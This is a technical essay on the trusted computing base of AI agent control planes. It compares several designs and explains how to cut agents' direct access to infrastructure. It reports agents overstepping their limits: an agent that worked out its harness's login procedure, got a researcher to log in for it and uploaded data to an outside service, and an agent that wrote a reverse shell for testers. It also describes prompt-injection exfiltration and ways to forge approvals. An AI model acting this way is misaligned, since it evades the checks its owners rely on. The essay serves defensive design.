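# Designing the trusted computing base of an AI control plane

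## What a trusted computing base is, and the parts of an AI control plane

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is the set of hardware, firmware and software components whose failure could break a stated security guarantee. Security engineers have used the idea for more than forty years to work out which parts of a system they must inspect closely and which can misbehave without breaking the guarantee.

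An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or changing a setting, and other software carries them out. A control plane is the part of a system that decides on and authorises changes, as opposed to the part that does the ordinary work. In a firewall, for example, passing or dropping network traffic is ordinary work, while editing the list of rules belongs to the control plane. An AI control plane decides whether each action an agent proposes on real infrastructure goes ahead. It guarantees, roughly, that no change reaches the live system unless it has passed the checks the owner's policy requires. Its trusted computing base (TCB) consists of every component whose failure could let an unchecked change through.

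### Trusted does not mean trustworthy

A component is "trusted" if the system's security depends on it, even if it is badly made. A hastily written service belongs to the TCB if its signature releases an action, while a well-tested dashboard that only displays results does not. Because a single bug in any trusted component can break the system's security, designers try to keep the TCB small.

ATIS's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from a telecommunications standards body, defines a TCB as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system". According to a note to the entry, correct enforcement depends on the mechanisms working correctly, being protected from interference, and having the right policy parameters. The last condition is easy to overlook, but a policy engine that works perfectly will still allow every action if somebody loads it with a rule permitting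 everything.

Whether a component is in the TCB also depends on the guarantee in question. A web server is usually outside the TCB of the operating system it runs on, because a break-in at the web server leaves the operating system's protections intact. But if the guarantee is that customers of an online shop cannot read each other's orders, and the web server enforces this, then the web server is inside the TCB.

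"Untrusted" also has two meanings. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an untrusted process either as a component that cannot affect the system's security even if it operates incorrectly or maliciously, or as one that nobody has examined, so that a careful designer must assume it contains logic for bypassing the security. An AI agent is untrusted from installation because nobody has examined it. Ensuring that it cannot affect the system's security takes engineering, which makes up most of the design of a control plane.

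### The reference monitor

The classic account of what a trusted mechanism should look like comes from the United States Air Force, which in the early 1970s wanted people with different security clearances, including people with none, to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's plan for making that safe. The panel assumed an attacker who already had a legitimate account and could write and run programs, so guarding the building and the telephone lines would not be enough. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

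Anderson attached three requirements:

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof. An attacker who can alter it can switch it off.
- Every access must invoke it. If some group of programs escapes the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus themselves, and they too have to be tamper-proof and open to analysis.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

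The panel applied these requirements to the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. Even if the operating system itself was treated as the monitor, it was too large, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had already broken into it in several penetration exercises.

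Anderson also considered penetration testing weak evidence of security. It can reveal flaws, but if the testers fail to break in, the system's security remains unknown. The reference monitor depends on reliable identification of users, physical protection, safe communications and working hardware, none of which the concept itself supplies.

### Complete mediation and least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. They acknowledged that no one knew how to build a large system without flaws, and they offered the principles as warnings of possible trouble, not as absolute rules. Two of the eight matter most for a control plane.

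Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. It is close to Anderson's demand that every access invoke the monitor, but Saltzer and Schroeder spelled out that the checks apply during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, as well as normal running. They were also suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because that result is wrong if the user's authority has since changed. The same problem arises when an agent gets an approval at two o'clock and acts on it at five.

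Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because only the programs that held the misused privilege need auditing. For example, a component that adds firewall rules should not also be able to delete databases, even if its code is excellent.

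Saltzer and Schroeder also gave a good reason to keep protection code small. Its flaws do not show up in ordinary use, because ordinary users do not try forbidden paths. Somebody has to find them by reading the code line by line, which works only if the code is short.

### Why the language model stays outside

A large language model is far too big to meet Anderson's size requirement. GCOS III was too big to analyse at 300,000 instructions, even though programmers had written each one for a purpose. A large language model consists of billions of learned numbers, and nobody can inspect them with any assurance of completeness. Its output also varies, because systems commonly pick each word by sampling from a set of probabilities. The same request can therefore produce a different proposal on the next run, and a model that passed a test once may fail it later.

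Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model follows them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a researcher who asks an agent to summarise several papers. One paper contains white text on a white background, which the researcher can't see but the model reads. The hidden text tells the agent to read sensitive files and send them out before it finishes the summary.

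The attack works because, in a typical agent, the operator's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved documents all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). The markers that label a passage as coming from the operator are also tokens, so an attacker can type them, and nothing in the sequence proves where a passage came from. Bhattarai and Vu compare this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects, say, a surname. The fix was to send the command and the surname to the database through separate channels, so the database no longer has to tell them apart.

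They also state the point as a theorem. If a system tells commands from data only by looking at the content of the text, then some text that an attacker could write will pass as a command with non-zero probability. The proof is only a sketch, and "non-zero" is a weak conclusion: it fits a model that falls for one attempt in ten million as well as one that falls for every second attempt. Bhattarai and Vu grant that training can bring the rate down. Their claim is that training alone cannot bring it to a guaranteed zero when an adversary chooses the inputs, and a component inside the TCB needs that kind of guarantee. The same argument applies to a second language model that somebody installs as a guard, if the guard reads the same mixed text. (And even a complete cure for prompt injection would leave the size problem where it was.)

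Their remedy is to split each action into three steps. The model proposes an action from a fixed vocabulary, a deterministic program that contains no language model decides whether to allow it, and a trusted adapter executes it. Hostile text can still change what the model proposes, but it cannot make the program allow an action that its rules forbid. This guarantee holds only if the program is correct and every action passes through it, so Anderson's requirements apply here too. The guarantee covers only whether an action is authorised, so someone with permission to send email can still send a harmful one.

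None of this works if the agent has another way to act. An agent with a standing credential for the firewall (one that stays usable between tasks) can change the firewall without approval. By Anderson's reasoning about programs that escape the check, that agent is inside the TCB, even if the architecture diagram shows it outside.

### A firewall request from start to finish

A control plane uses two tools from cryptography, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data of any size. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to find different data with the same hash. The National Academies' *Appendix F Glossary* defines a digital signature as data that only an agent knowing some secret can generate, so a signature is evidence that this agent generated it. Shirey points out that anyone can sign a forged document with their own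 key. The recipient detects the forgery by checking the signature against the supposed signer's true public key.

Suppose an online service has slowed down. An operations agent diagnosing the fault reads the monitoring data and concludes that the firewall is blocking legitimate traffic. It asks to open port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, to the address range 10.0.0.0/16. That range covers the 65,536 addresses that begin with 10.0, all reserved for private networks. The request is adapted from one in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026), which traces it through the paper's own design for a cloud control plane and specifies the port but no address range. The paper's prototype ran on a single workstation and acted on simulated cloud services, so the sequence below describes how such a system should work rather than what happened in production.

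The agent is the proposer, which can request actions but has no power to perform them. A compiler rewrites each request as an execution contract, a fixed, typed form that names the operation (add a rule for incoming traffic), the target (a group of firewall rules called sg-01), the parameters (port 443, from 10.0.0.0/16) and any limits. He and Yu's contract also states how to undo the change, in this case by deleting the rule. The compiler rejects any request that is malformed or for an operation the system does not support.

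The policy engine then evaluates the owner's rules over the contract, without using the agent's explanation of why the change is a good idea. It rejects some contracts outright, and some harmless ones need no further approval. Firewall changes are among the risky ones. He and Yu's example is one level below the actions that no agent may ever take on their six-level scale, so it needs approval from several automated validators and from human operators.

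At this point the control plane must assess whether the requested action makes sense, which a classic reference monitor did not do. Anderson's mechanism looked up whether a given user may touch a given file. Such a lookup can establish that this operations team may edit firewall rules, but not that this edit is a sensible response to this outage. To assess that, the trusted components consult oracles, which are components outside the TCB whose answers they take into account. Telemetry sources report that the service is slow and how the firewall is currently set. Validator models read the contract and this evidence, and each returns a signed vote. The human approvers see the contract and a summary of the evidence, and they sign too. Each signature covers the contract and a hash of the evidence, so nobody can reuse an approval for another request.

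The admission service is designed on the assumption that any oracle may be wrong. It confirms that all the required checks have passed and that the signatures are genuine. It then signs a certificate, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for this one contract. If the agent had asked to open port 22, used for remote login, to the whole internet, a security validator in He and Yu's design would have vetoed the request, and the service would not have signed a certificate.

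The certificate goes to the broker, the component that holds or creates the credentials for the firewall. The broker verifies the certificate, confirms that nobody has withdrawn the permission and that the firewall has not changed in the meantime, and adds the rule. The ledger, an append-only record, stores the certificate and the outcome. Port 443 is now open to the private range, and the agent never touched the firewall or a password for it.

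We can also use the trace to find the TCB, by considering what an attacker could do after compromising each component in turn. An attacker who fully controls the agent can submit bad requests and waste the time of validators and reviewers, but each request still has to pass the checks. An attacker who steals the admission service's signing key can sign a certificate that opens port 22 to the entire internet, and the broker will accept it because the signature is valid. Compromising a validator falls between these cases. The attacker can cast a dishonest vote, which may tip a close decision, but cannot sign for the other validators and has no credential for the firewall.

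## Deciding which components must be trusted

The firewall trace found trusted components by looking at what an attacker gains from taking over each one. This works for any control plane, because it follows directly from the definition of a TCB. It takes three steps:

1. State one guarantee, precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a given event broke it.
2. Pick one component and replace it with an adversary. The adversary has every key, credential and network connection that the component had, and can produce any output. Every other component keeps working normally.
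3. If the guarantee can now fail, the component belongs to the TCB for that guarantee. Restore the component and repeat the test with the next one.

A component can make mistakes even when it is working normally. For example, a validator model may occasionally approve a bad change, and an adversary elsewhere in the system can exploit such mistakes.

The test applies to one guarantee at a time because a component may have to be trusted for one guarantee but not another, as with the online shop's web server. Designers often publish a single list of trusted components for several guarantees, which makes their lists hard to compare.

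### Components against guarantees

The owner of a control plane might want at least five guarantees from it:

- Certificate guarantee: no change reaches the live system without a valid certificate for exactly that change, issued after the checks that the policy requires.
- Safety guarantee: a change that has a certificate does no harm.
- Records guarantee: every change that reaches the live system appears in the ledger with its certificate, and stays there unaltered.
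- Secrecy guarantee: the broker's credentials, and the evidence collected about the owner's systems, reach nobody who should not have them.
- Availability guarantee: legitimate requests get an answer in reasonable time.

The table below applies the test to a control plane like the one in the firewall example. It includes two components that the trace omitted. A consequence scorer estimates how risky each contract is, which helps determine the approvals the contract needs. A revocation controller withdraws permissions by advancing a counter called the revocation epoch, which invalidates every certificate issued under an earlier value. "In" means the component belongs to the TCB for that guarantee.

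| Component | Certificate | Safety | Records | Secrecy | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Out | In | Out | In, for evidence it can read | In, unless something limits its request rate |
| Compiler | Out, under conditions given below | In | Out | Out | In |
| Telemetry sources and evidence collector | Out | In | Out | In | In |
| Consequence scorer | Depends on the wording | In | Out | In | In |
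| Validators | Out | In | Out | In | In |
| Human approvers and their console | Out, if a signature counts as approval | In | Out | In | In |
| Policy engine | In | In | Out | Out | In |
| Admission service and its signing key | In | In | Out | In | In |
| Revocation controller | In | In | Out | Out | In |
| Broker | In | In | In | In | In |
| Ledger | Out, unless it tracks used certificates | Out, unless it tracks used certificates | In | Out, if it stores only hashes of evidence | In |
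| Target platform | In | In | In | In | In |
| Machines and operating systems under the trusted components | In | In | In | In | In |

Almost every component is marked in the safety column, even the agent. He and Yu ran 500 prepared contracts through their prototype five times and found an unsafe admission rate of 0.4%, with every component honest. A hostile agent would search for requests that the checks get wrong and send those instead of a fixed set. So a designer who promises safety has to put the language model back into the TCB, despite its size.

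The records guarantee depends on far fewer components. An attacker who controls the admission service can sign improper certificates, but an uncompromised broker still records each one with its outcome. The broker must be trusted because it could act without recording it. The target platform must also be trusted because it could accept a change that never went through the broker.

The secrecy column includes the validators, even though they hold no credentials, because each one receives the contract and the evidence in full. If a validator is a model hosted by an outside company, the owner's telemetry and incident tickets go to that company.

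Every component can break availability, largely because these systems fail closed, meaning they refuse an action when they cannot complete a required check. He and Yu's broker rejects high-risk actions if it cannot get fresh revocation data. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes an authorisation layer for agents that delegate work to one another, which denies every action while its record store is unreachable. Failing closed protects the certificate guarantee but reduces availability, so the two need separate TCB lists.

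Replacing one component at a time also misses failures that require two compromised components. He and Yu's prototype has three validators and requires two approvals, and its security validator can veto. An attacker who controls one validator still needs another to make a mistake, but controlling two, including the security validator, is enough to secure approval. The test therefore also has to replace groups of components, starting with those that share a model, a machine or an administrator's password. Muruaga's threat model starts from a single compromised participant and covers several at once as a separate case.

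### Where He and Yu draw the line

He and Yu put six components in the TCB: the admission service (which they call the assurance airlock), the policy engine, the ledger, the revocation controller, the private signing keys and the broker. They leave out the compiler, the evidence collector, the consequence scorer, the validators and the approval console, and call these "security-relevant". A table in their threat analysis splits the evidence collector into an untrusted part that gathers data and a trusted part that verifies signatures. The table omits the compiler, the scorer and the console.

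"Security-relevant" is an awkward category. It acknowledges that a component matters without identifying the guarantee it matters to.

For the certificate guarantee, most of the partition passes the test. He and Yu's proof sketch makes four assumptions: the infrastructure accepts changes only from the broker, the broker rejects invalid signatures, nobody has stolen the admission service's key, and the active policy determines which checks are required. None of these assumptions is about the validators. If an attacker controls a validator and votes for a bad change, the required vote has still taken place and the signature on it is genuine.

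The ledger is on the TCB list, but it is not in the assumptions either. He and Yu need it instead to reconstruct decisions afterwards.

The scorer is a harder case. In the firewall example, it gives the contract a score of 8.5, which sends the change to human operators. An attacker who controls the scorer could return a score that puts the change at the same risk level as restarting a stateless service, which requires only the policy engine's rules. The admission service would then sign a certificate containing the false score, and no human would see the request.

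Whether this breaks the certificate guarantee depends on how the owner wrote the policy. The formal version in He and Yu requires a contract to pass the checks on its selected path, and the scorer's score determines that path. If a false score selects a different path, a contract that passes the checks on that path still meets the formal condition. But an owner who understood the policy as "a human approves every firewall change" would say the guarantee had failed.

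As a remedy, the design lets policy set minimum checks for a class of action, which a low score cannot override. If the owner writes the firewall rule that way, the scorer is outside the TCB for that rule, but it stays in the TCB if the rule is "a human approves every change that scores above 8".

Some emergency controls also depend on components outside the TCB. During an incident, the revocation controller can cap the risk level at which agents may act without a human, but He and Yu have the scorer enforce the cap, so an attacker who controlled the scorer could ignore it. They have the group of validators enforce the removal of a compromised validator. The owner still has an emergency control inside the TCB, because the admission service can suspend a whole class of actions, but this is less precise than the cap.

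The argument for leaving the scorer outside the trusted computing base does not hold for the safety guarantee. The scorer chose the same path as three human experts 96.8% of the time, so about one contract in thirty went to a path the experts would not have chosen. This figure does not separate contracts that got too many checks from those that got too few, but He and Yu acknowledge that the scorer can underestimate risk when dependencies are hidden.

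### Whether a compiler can defeat the certificate guarantee

Suppose an attacker controls the compiler, and the agent asks to open port 443 to the private range. The compiler instead writes a contract that opens port 22 to the whole internet. Everything downstream works from the contract, so the policy engine, validators and human approvers all evaluate the port 22 change. They will probably reject it, but if they approve it, the certificate specifies port 22 and the broker opens it. Nobody asked for this change, but it has a valid certificate, so the certificate guarantee holds.

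This works only because compilation comes before the checks. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026), an earlier protocol by the same two people, evaluates the agent's stated intent first and compiles it into a contract after approval. An attacker who controls that compiler can wait for approval of port 443 and then write a contract for port 22. OpenKedge's TCB therefore includes the compiler, while the later design can leave it out.

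Even with the order right, a compiler could get around the certificate in at least three ways.

One way to get an unapproved action past a valid signature is to write a contract that can be read in two ways. A document in JSON, a common text format for structured data, can contain the same field twice, such as a port of 443 followed by a port of 22. Some programs keep the first value and others keep the last. If the policy engine and the validators read 443 but the broker reads 22, the signature is valid and the broker opens a port that nobody approved.

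The usual defence is a canonical form, a single fixed sequence of bytes for each distinct request. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control plane that puts each request into canonical form, hashes it and ties the authorisation to the hash. In the paper's sample trace, three versions of an email request produce the same hash. Two list the fields in a different order, and the third has a stray space and an extra empty field.

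This removes the ambiguity, but the canonicalising code now determines which differences between requests affect the hash. An attacker who controlled it could give two different emails the same hash, and if the tool then runs the original request, approval of one email would release the other. The certificate guarantee needs different requests to get different hashes. Fatmi's determinism test, in which 10,000 runs all gave one hash, shows only that equivalent requests get the same hash.

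The compiler could also interfere with the final command. A cloud service can't execute a contract, so some program has to translate it into a call that the service accepts. If the broker takes that call from the compiler, or runs the compiler's code to produce it, the attacker can show the validators one thing and send the firewall another. The test therefore puts any program that translates an approved action into a real call inside the TCB. Bhattarai and Vu include "tool adapters/compilers" in their TCB, and their adapters do this translation. This doesn't contradict He and Yu, who leave their compiler out of the TCB, because that compiler does the earlier translation into a contract.

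The third way is to steal the admission service's key, which is easy if both programs run in the same process. He and Yu's component table places the compiler, the evidence collector and the scorer at the admission service's boundary. Their list of the prototype's processes includes an admission service and a policy engine but no separate compiler or scorer. If the compiler ran inside the admission service, an attacker who took over the compiler could sign certificates directly, even if the design called the compiler untrusted.

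The compiler can stay outside the TCB for He and Yu's certificate guarantee if it runs before the checks and in its own process, its contracts are unambiguous, and the broker builds the final call from the certified fields. It is inside the TCB for the safety guarantee even if all these conditions hold. For example, a compiler could split one dangerous plan into several contracts that each look harmless, and He and Yu warn that individually approved steps can add up to an outage or a data leak.

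### How other designs draw it

Three more designs complete the comparison. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a layer above Linux or Windows that controls agents' use of tools. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a small program, called a kernel, that records everything agents do on a person's own computer. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, which runs agents on rented cloud machines and protects the agents from the cloud company.

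| Design | Main guarantee | What the guarantee rests on | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Yu | No infrastructure change without a certificate | Admission service, policy engine, ledger, revocation controller, signing keys, broker | Agent, compiler, evidence collector, scorer, validators, approval console |
| Fatmi | No action without a signed authorisation | Authorisation layer, and executors that refuse unauthorised actions | Agent's reasoning |
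| Bhattarai and Vu | No denied action and no forbidden flow of information | Parser, policy engine, information labeller and flow checker, tool adapters, log | Language model |
| Sharma and Shah | No side effect without a deterministic decision to allow it | Policy engine, capability checks, mediation layer, sandbox controls, audit, state management | Language models, retrieval models, summarisers, classifiers |
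| Muruaga | Authority never widens as agents delegate, and forbidden combinations of actions never run | Identity provider, policy decision and enforcement points, signed policy, approval service, record store | Model outputs, tool outputs, documents, messages between agents |
| Zhang | A complete, tamper-evident record | Kernel, and the hardware by assumption | Agents, tools, remote consoles, network |
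| Bodea and colleagues | Agents' data and state stay private and intact | Confidential-computing hardware and Omega's runtime | Cloud company's software, external services |

The lists of trusted components differ partly because the guarantees differ. Bhattarai and Vu promise to control where information goes as well as which actions run, so they trust a component that labels data as confidential or public. If an attacker relabelled a confidential file as public, the flow checker would let it out. He and Yu don't promise to control where information goes, so their list has no labeller.

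The designs treat human approval differently mainly because their approval mechanisms differ. He and Yu expect operators to make mistakes, so they leave the operators and their console outside the TCB and rely on the admission service to verify signatures. Muruaga puts the approval service inside the TCB because high-impact actions in that design require an approval token, and anyone who controls the service could issue tokens that no human agreed to.

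An attacker who controls He and Yu's console could still show the operator the contract for port 443 while submitting the contract for port 22 for signature. The signature would be genuine, so the certificate guarantee still holds if the policy requires only a signature. If the policy requires a person to have read and approved the change, the console is in the TCB.

On a personal computer, the owner usually has root access, meaning full control of the machine, and could stop the kernel and rewrite the log. Zhang excludes this attack, which is reasonable if the record exists for the owner's own benefit. But Zhang also wants outsiders to be able to verify the record, and they would suspect the owner first. Zhang concedes that defending against root access would take hardware protection and copies of the log's fingerprint held elsewhere, and leaves the hardware protection to future work.

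Zhang and Muruaga distrust tools, while Fatmi depends on executors at the tools to enforce the rules, because the designs need different things from a tool. A hostile tool can mislead an agent that only reads its output, but it can't authorise anything that way. If the system checks the signature at the tool, however, a hostile tool can skip the check.

Fatmi tested executors that do check for authorisation. None of 10,000 direct calls without an authorisation succeeded, and neither did 10,000 calls through a different client library. However, Fatmi also reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal running, defined as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid authorisation. Taken literally, this means about seven attempts in 10,000 ran unauthorised. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test software deliberately injected. These executors were built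 for the test, on one workstation, and the results don't apply to ordinary cloud services, which accept a call from anyone with a working credential.

The most important omission from the lists is the target platform. He and Yu assume that the infrastructure accepts changes only from the broker. If the cloud service also accepts changes from a forgotten administrator account, an agent that finds the account's password can make changes without a certificate. The platform's own access control is in the TCB because, under the replacement test, assuming that a component behaves correctly is the same as trusting it. He and Yu state the assumption but leave the access control off their list, and different guarantees do not explain the omission.

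Sharma and Shah warn more explicitly that agents could bypass a control plane that runs as ordinary software, and they want operating-system and network controls to force all traffic through it. The operating system then has to be in the TCB, but it isn't on their list either.

Only Bodea and colleagues treat the cloud company as an adversary. They rely on trusted execution environments (TEEs), processor features that isolate a program from the machine's operator. In the other designs, whoever runs the host machine could in principle read the signing key from memory. A TEE removes the host from the TCB for the certificate and secrecy guarantees, provided the isolation holds. It does not protect availability, because the host's operator can refuse to run the program. Bodea and colleagues exclude denial-of-service attacks for this or a similar reason.

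If an infrastructure agent manages a firewall owned by the cloud company that hosts the control plane, the company can change the firewall directly, so it remains in the TCB as the target platform even if running the control plane in a TEE removes it as host. The TEE still helps keep the control plane's keys and data private, but it cannot give the owner a certificate guarantee against that company.

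### Why the designers claim so little

He and Yu's core claim, which they call "intentionally narrow," is that an agent's reasoning alone cannot give it authority to act. Fatmi likewise excludes whether an action is a good idea, and argues that trying to enforce good judgment would destroy the properties that make the boundary dependable. The same request under the same policy and system state should always get the same decision, and nobody knows how to judge whether an action is wise that way.

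This is a strong argument. The components in the certificate column can be ordinary programs with fixed rules, which engineers can read, test and perhaps prove correct. The safety column mostly adds models, sensors and people.

A system can keep its guarantee and still allow harm. Muruaga measured this with InjecAgent, a public set of 1,054 prompt-injection cases, by checking whether the authorisation layer would block the attacker's action once the injected prompt had manipulated the model. With a complete list of forbidden combinations, the layer blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. But 60.4% of the 510 attacks that cause direct harm still succeeded, each through a single action that the agent had permission to take. Muruaga correctly places these attacks outside the design's scope, but an owner who read only the theorem might not expect so many to succeed.

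The OpenKedge paper (He and Yu) makes the same complaint about conventional access control: "authorized actions are not necessarily safe actions". Its certificate improves on a bare permission but certifies only that the checks took place. An owner who wants to know how often certified changes go wrong has to measure that separately.

### The cost of a wrong boundary

If the TCB is drawn too small, a critical component is left unprotected because it appears outside the boundary. Muruaga measured an example on another public benchmark, Agent Security Bench. The authorisation layer sorts tools into classes, such as "read" and "send external", and forbids certain combinations. It blocked 140 of 200 stealthy attacks. The other 60 used two types of data-exporting tool that the benchmark's classifier had labelled "write". With the correct label, an existing rule would have stopped the attacks using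 either type.

Muruaga attributes the failure to the labels, not the enforcement mechanism. That diagnosis is fair, but the data would still have leaked. Under the replacement test, whatever assigns the labels belongs in the TCB and needs the same protection as the rules.

A TCB that is too large fails more slowly than one that is too small. Zhang criticises AIOS, an earlier operating system for agents, for making the language model the TCB. Adding the validators in He and Yu's design to the TCB would cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. Their reliability can change whenever somebody updates a model or a prompt, so every update would need the same kind of review as a change to the broker. Either the reviews would become a formality or the updates would stop. Engineering effort is also limited. Bhattarai and Vu want memory-safe code, strict sandboxes for the adapters and formal verification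 of the parser and policy engine, which is only realistic if the TCB consists of a few small programs.

Designers can sometimes shrink the TCB by splitting a component, as He and Yu do with the evidence collector. The large, messy part that gathers data stays outside the TCB, and a small trusted part verifies the signatures on that data. This works when the small part can check everything the guarantee depends on. A valid signature shows which sensor sent a reading but not whether the reading is true, so the sensor remains in the TCB for the safety guarantee.

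## Removing the agent's direct access

The partition achieves nothing if the agent can change the firewall without going through the broker, for example with the password of a forgotten administrator account. The admission service, broker and ledger would all keep working correctly without detecting the change.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) treats direct access as the first case in its security proof. Besides its earlier assumption that the target accepts changes only from the broker, it assumes that the agent holds no credential that can change production systems. The owner must make both assumptions true through configuration. Each also limits the harm if the other fails. A password the agent finds is useless if the target rejects that account, and a gap in the target's rules does less harm if the agent has no credentials.

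The work takes five steps:

1. List every route by which a change could reach the live system.
2. Remove standing credentials from the agent and its surroundings.
3. Make the target refuse changes from every identity except the broker's.
4. Restrict the agent's outbound network connections, known as egress.
5. Try each route from the agent's position and confirm that it fails.

### Routes that agents and attackers have used

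Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment.* (2026), Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe failures that led them to redesign it, including two that happened without anyone attacking the agent. In the first, during an early test, the agent's short-lived token for the code-hosting service GitHub expired. The agent read the source code of its harness, the software that runs the model and fetches its credentials, and worked out the login procedure. It then asked a researcher to complete a login and saved the new tokens to disk. In the second, the agent had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.

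NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, reports what the company's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, learned from six months of assessments. Four failures kept recurring:

- Anyone on the internal network could use the agent, including people without the rights it held.
- The agent's tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited outbound connections.
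- Secrets sat in plain text where the agent could read them.

These failures make each other worse. When the testers told an agent that they were "debugging", it often complied. One agent wrote and ran a reverse shell for them, a program that connects out to an attacker and accepts commands.

Both companies describe their own work, and neither gives failure rates. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested, and its remedies include its own sandbox, OpenShell. The accounts are good evidence that these routes exist in practice, but not of how common they are. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported agents acting beyond their intended boundaries in the summer of 2026.

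### Listing the routes

Listing the agent's access routes is easier when the owner starts from each resource rather than from the agent. The owner asks which identities and programs can change the resource, and then whether the agent could use, obtain or influence any of them. Access logs help, but they miss routes that nobody has used yet and routes that leave no log entry.

| Route | How a change avoids the broker | What closes the route |
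|---|---|---|
| Standing credentials | The agent finds a key in its environment, a repository, a command history or a tool's saved login | Remove the key and deny its identity at the target |
| A person's account | The agent persuades someone to log in for it or approve an action under their own account | Deny production changes from everyday accounts, and keep break-glass accounts away from agents |
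| Another tool | A second tool reaches the same service without the check | Remove write access from every tool's identity |
| New workloads | The agent starts a job that runs under a more powerful identity | Deny the agent the right to assign that identity |
| Exempt identities | The platform's general denial does not apply to certain accounts or roles | Keep agents and protected resources away from those accounts, and control the roles separately |
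| Rights that lead to other rights | The agent issues itself a token, impersonates another account or edits the access rules | Remove those rights as well as direct write access |
| Interfaces below the main one | A machine or database accepts commands that the main interface never sees | Restrict network and file access to it |
| Files that other software obeys | A trusted program runs or applies something the agent wrote | Block the write, or require a certificate before the program acts |

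### Taking credentials out of the agent's reach

Deleting a key from the agent's configuration is rarely enough. NVIDIA's testers found tokens in code repositories, command histories and files where command-line tools save their logins. An agent that can run commands can also print environment variables, which programmers often use to pass secrets to a program without storing them on disk.

The agent still has to log in to some services, if only to read from them. Azure SRE Agent therefore lets the agent use credentials without holding them. The reasoning software runs separately from code written by the model, which runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. When a tool in the microVM requests a credential, it gets a placeholder that does not work anywhere else. A proxy outside the microVM adds a real, short-lived credential to the outgoing request only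 after checking that the placeholder belongs to the current tool call, matches the approved destination and operation, and has not been used before. According to Microsoft, a placeholder for one repository will not work for another.

Microsoft's security overview for the product is less clear. In one passage, a separate service issues a token to the tool's process. In another, the proxy attaches the token and the tool never handles it. This matters because code running in a process that holds a token may be able to copy it.

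Hiding a credential also does not limit what the agent can do with it. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, customers can give the agent's identity "contributor" roles, which can change resources, and the product's Autonomous mode uses that identity directly. The agent then has standing authority even if it never sees a token. Mehta and Agarwal describe a stricter production rule: reads run freely, a human approves every write, and the system blocks deletions. They are still building a guard that would allow low-risk writes without human approval.

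If the agent's identity lacks a permission, the product can ask a user to approve the action and then run it with that user's credentials. In a system with a broker, this would let the agent bypass the broker unless the target also refused the user's account.

### Denying other identities on AWS

On Amazon Web Services (AWS), He and Yu combine three controls. The first is a service control policy, which limits what identities across an organisation's accounts may do. Their policy denies high-risk changes unless they come from the broker's role or a session that the broker started. (A role is an identity that a program takes on temporarily, and a session is one period of using it.) The policy still blocks these changes if an administrator later gives the agent's role full rights by mistake.

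The second is a permission boundary, an upper limit on what a particular role can do. The agent's boundary limits it to submitting proposals and reading evidence.

The third is a set of session tags, which are labels attached to a session. The roles that can change production require tags naming the certificate, its nonce, its issuer and the risk level. Whoever starts a session supplies its tags, so the tags protect production only because the broker alone can start sessions in those roles.

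For the request to open port 443, the broker's session can only add incoming rules to sg-01. AWS's access rules may not be able to restrict the port or the address range, so the call also passes through a proxy that checks both against the contract. If neither AWS nor the proxy can enforce one of the contract's limits, the broker refuses the request.

AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* lists exceptions to the organisation-wide denial for the management account, which administers the organisation, and for service-linked roles, which AWS's own services use. The denial also does not cover identities outside the organisation that a resource's own policy lets in. A resource control policy can close some of this gap by limiting what identities may do to the organisation's resources, but it does not apply to resources in the management account either. Agents and the resources they manage should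 therefore be kept out of that account.

Leaving an action out of a permissions boundary is weaker than explicitly denying it. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user called Nikhil, whose boundary explicitly denies access to a store of logs but does not mention stored secrets. He can read a secret if the secret's own policy grants him access, but he can't access the log store even if its policy does the same. An agent usually runs under a role, where omission leaves a smaller gap. The omitted action is still allowed if a resource in the same account grants access to the specific session instead of the role. He and Yu write that the agent's boundary should "exclude" changes to production, which could mean either omission or denial. Explicit denial is safer, and it should also cover secrets, since a secret may be a password that opens another route to production.

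### Denying other identities on Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs software in containers across a group of machines, called nodes. Changes normally go through its API server. He and Yu withhold the "create", "update", "patch" and "delete" rights on protected resources from agents' accounts and give them only to the broker's account.

The prototype adds an admission webhook, a program that the API server calls before it accepts a change. The webhook rejects any protected change that lacks a certificate identifier and a nonce. Anyone with write access could make up those two values, so the prototype also looks them up in the broker's ledger. The webhook therefore blocks protected changes from a forgotten administrator account even if the access rules still allow them.

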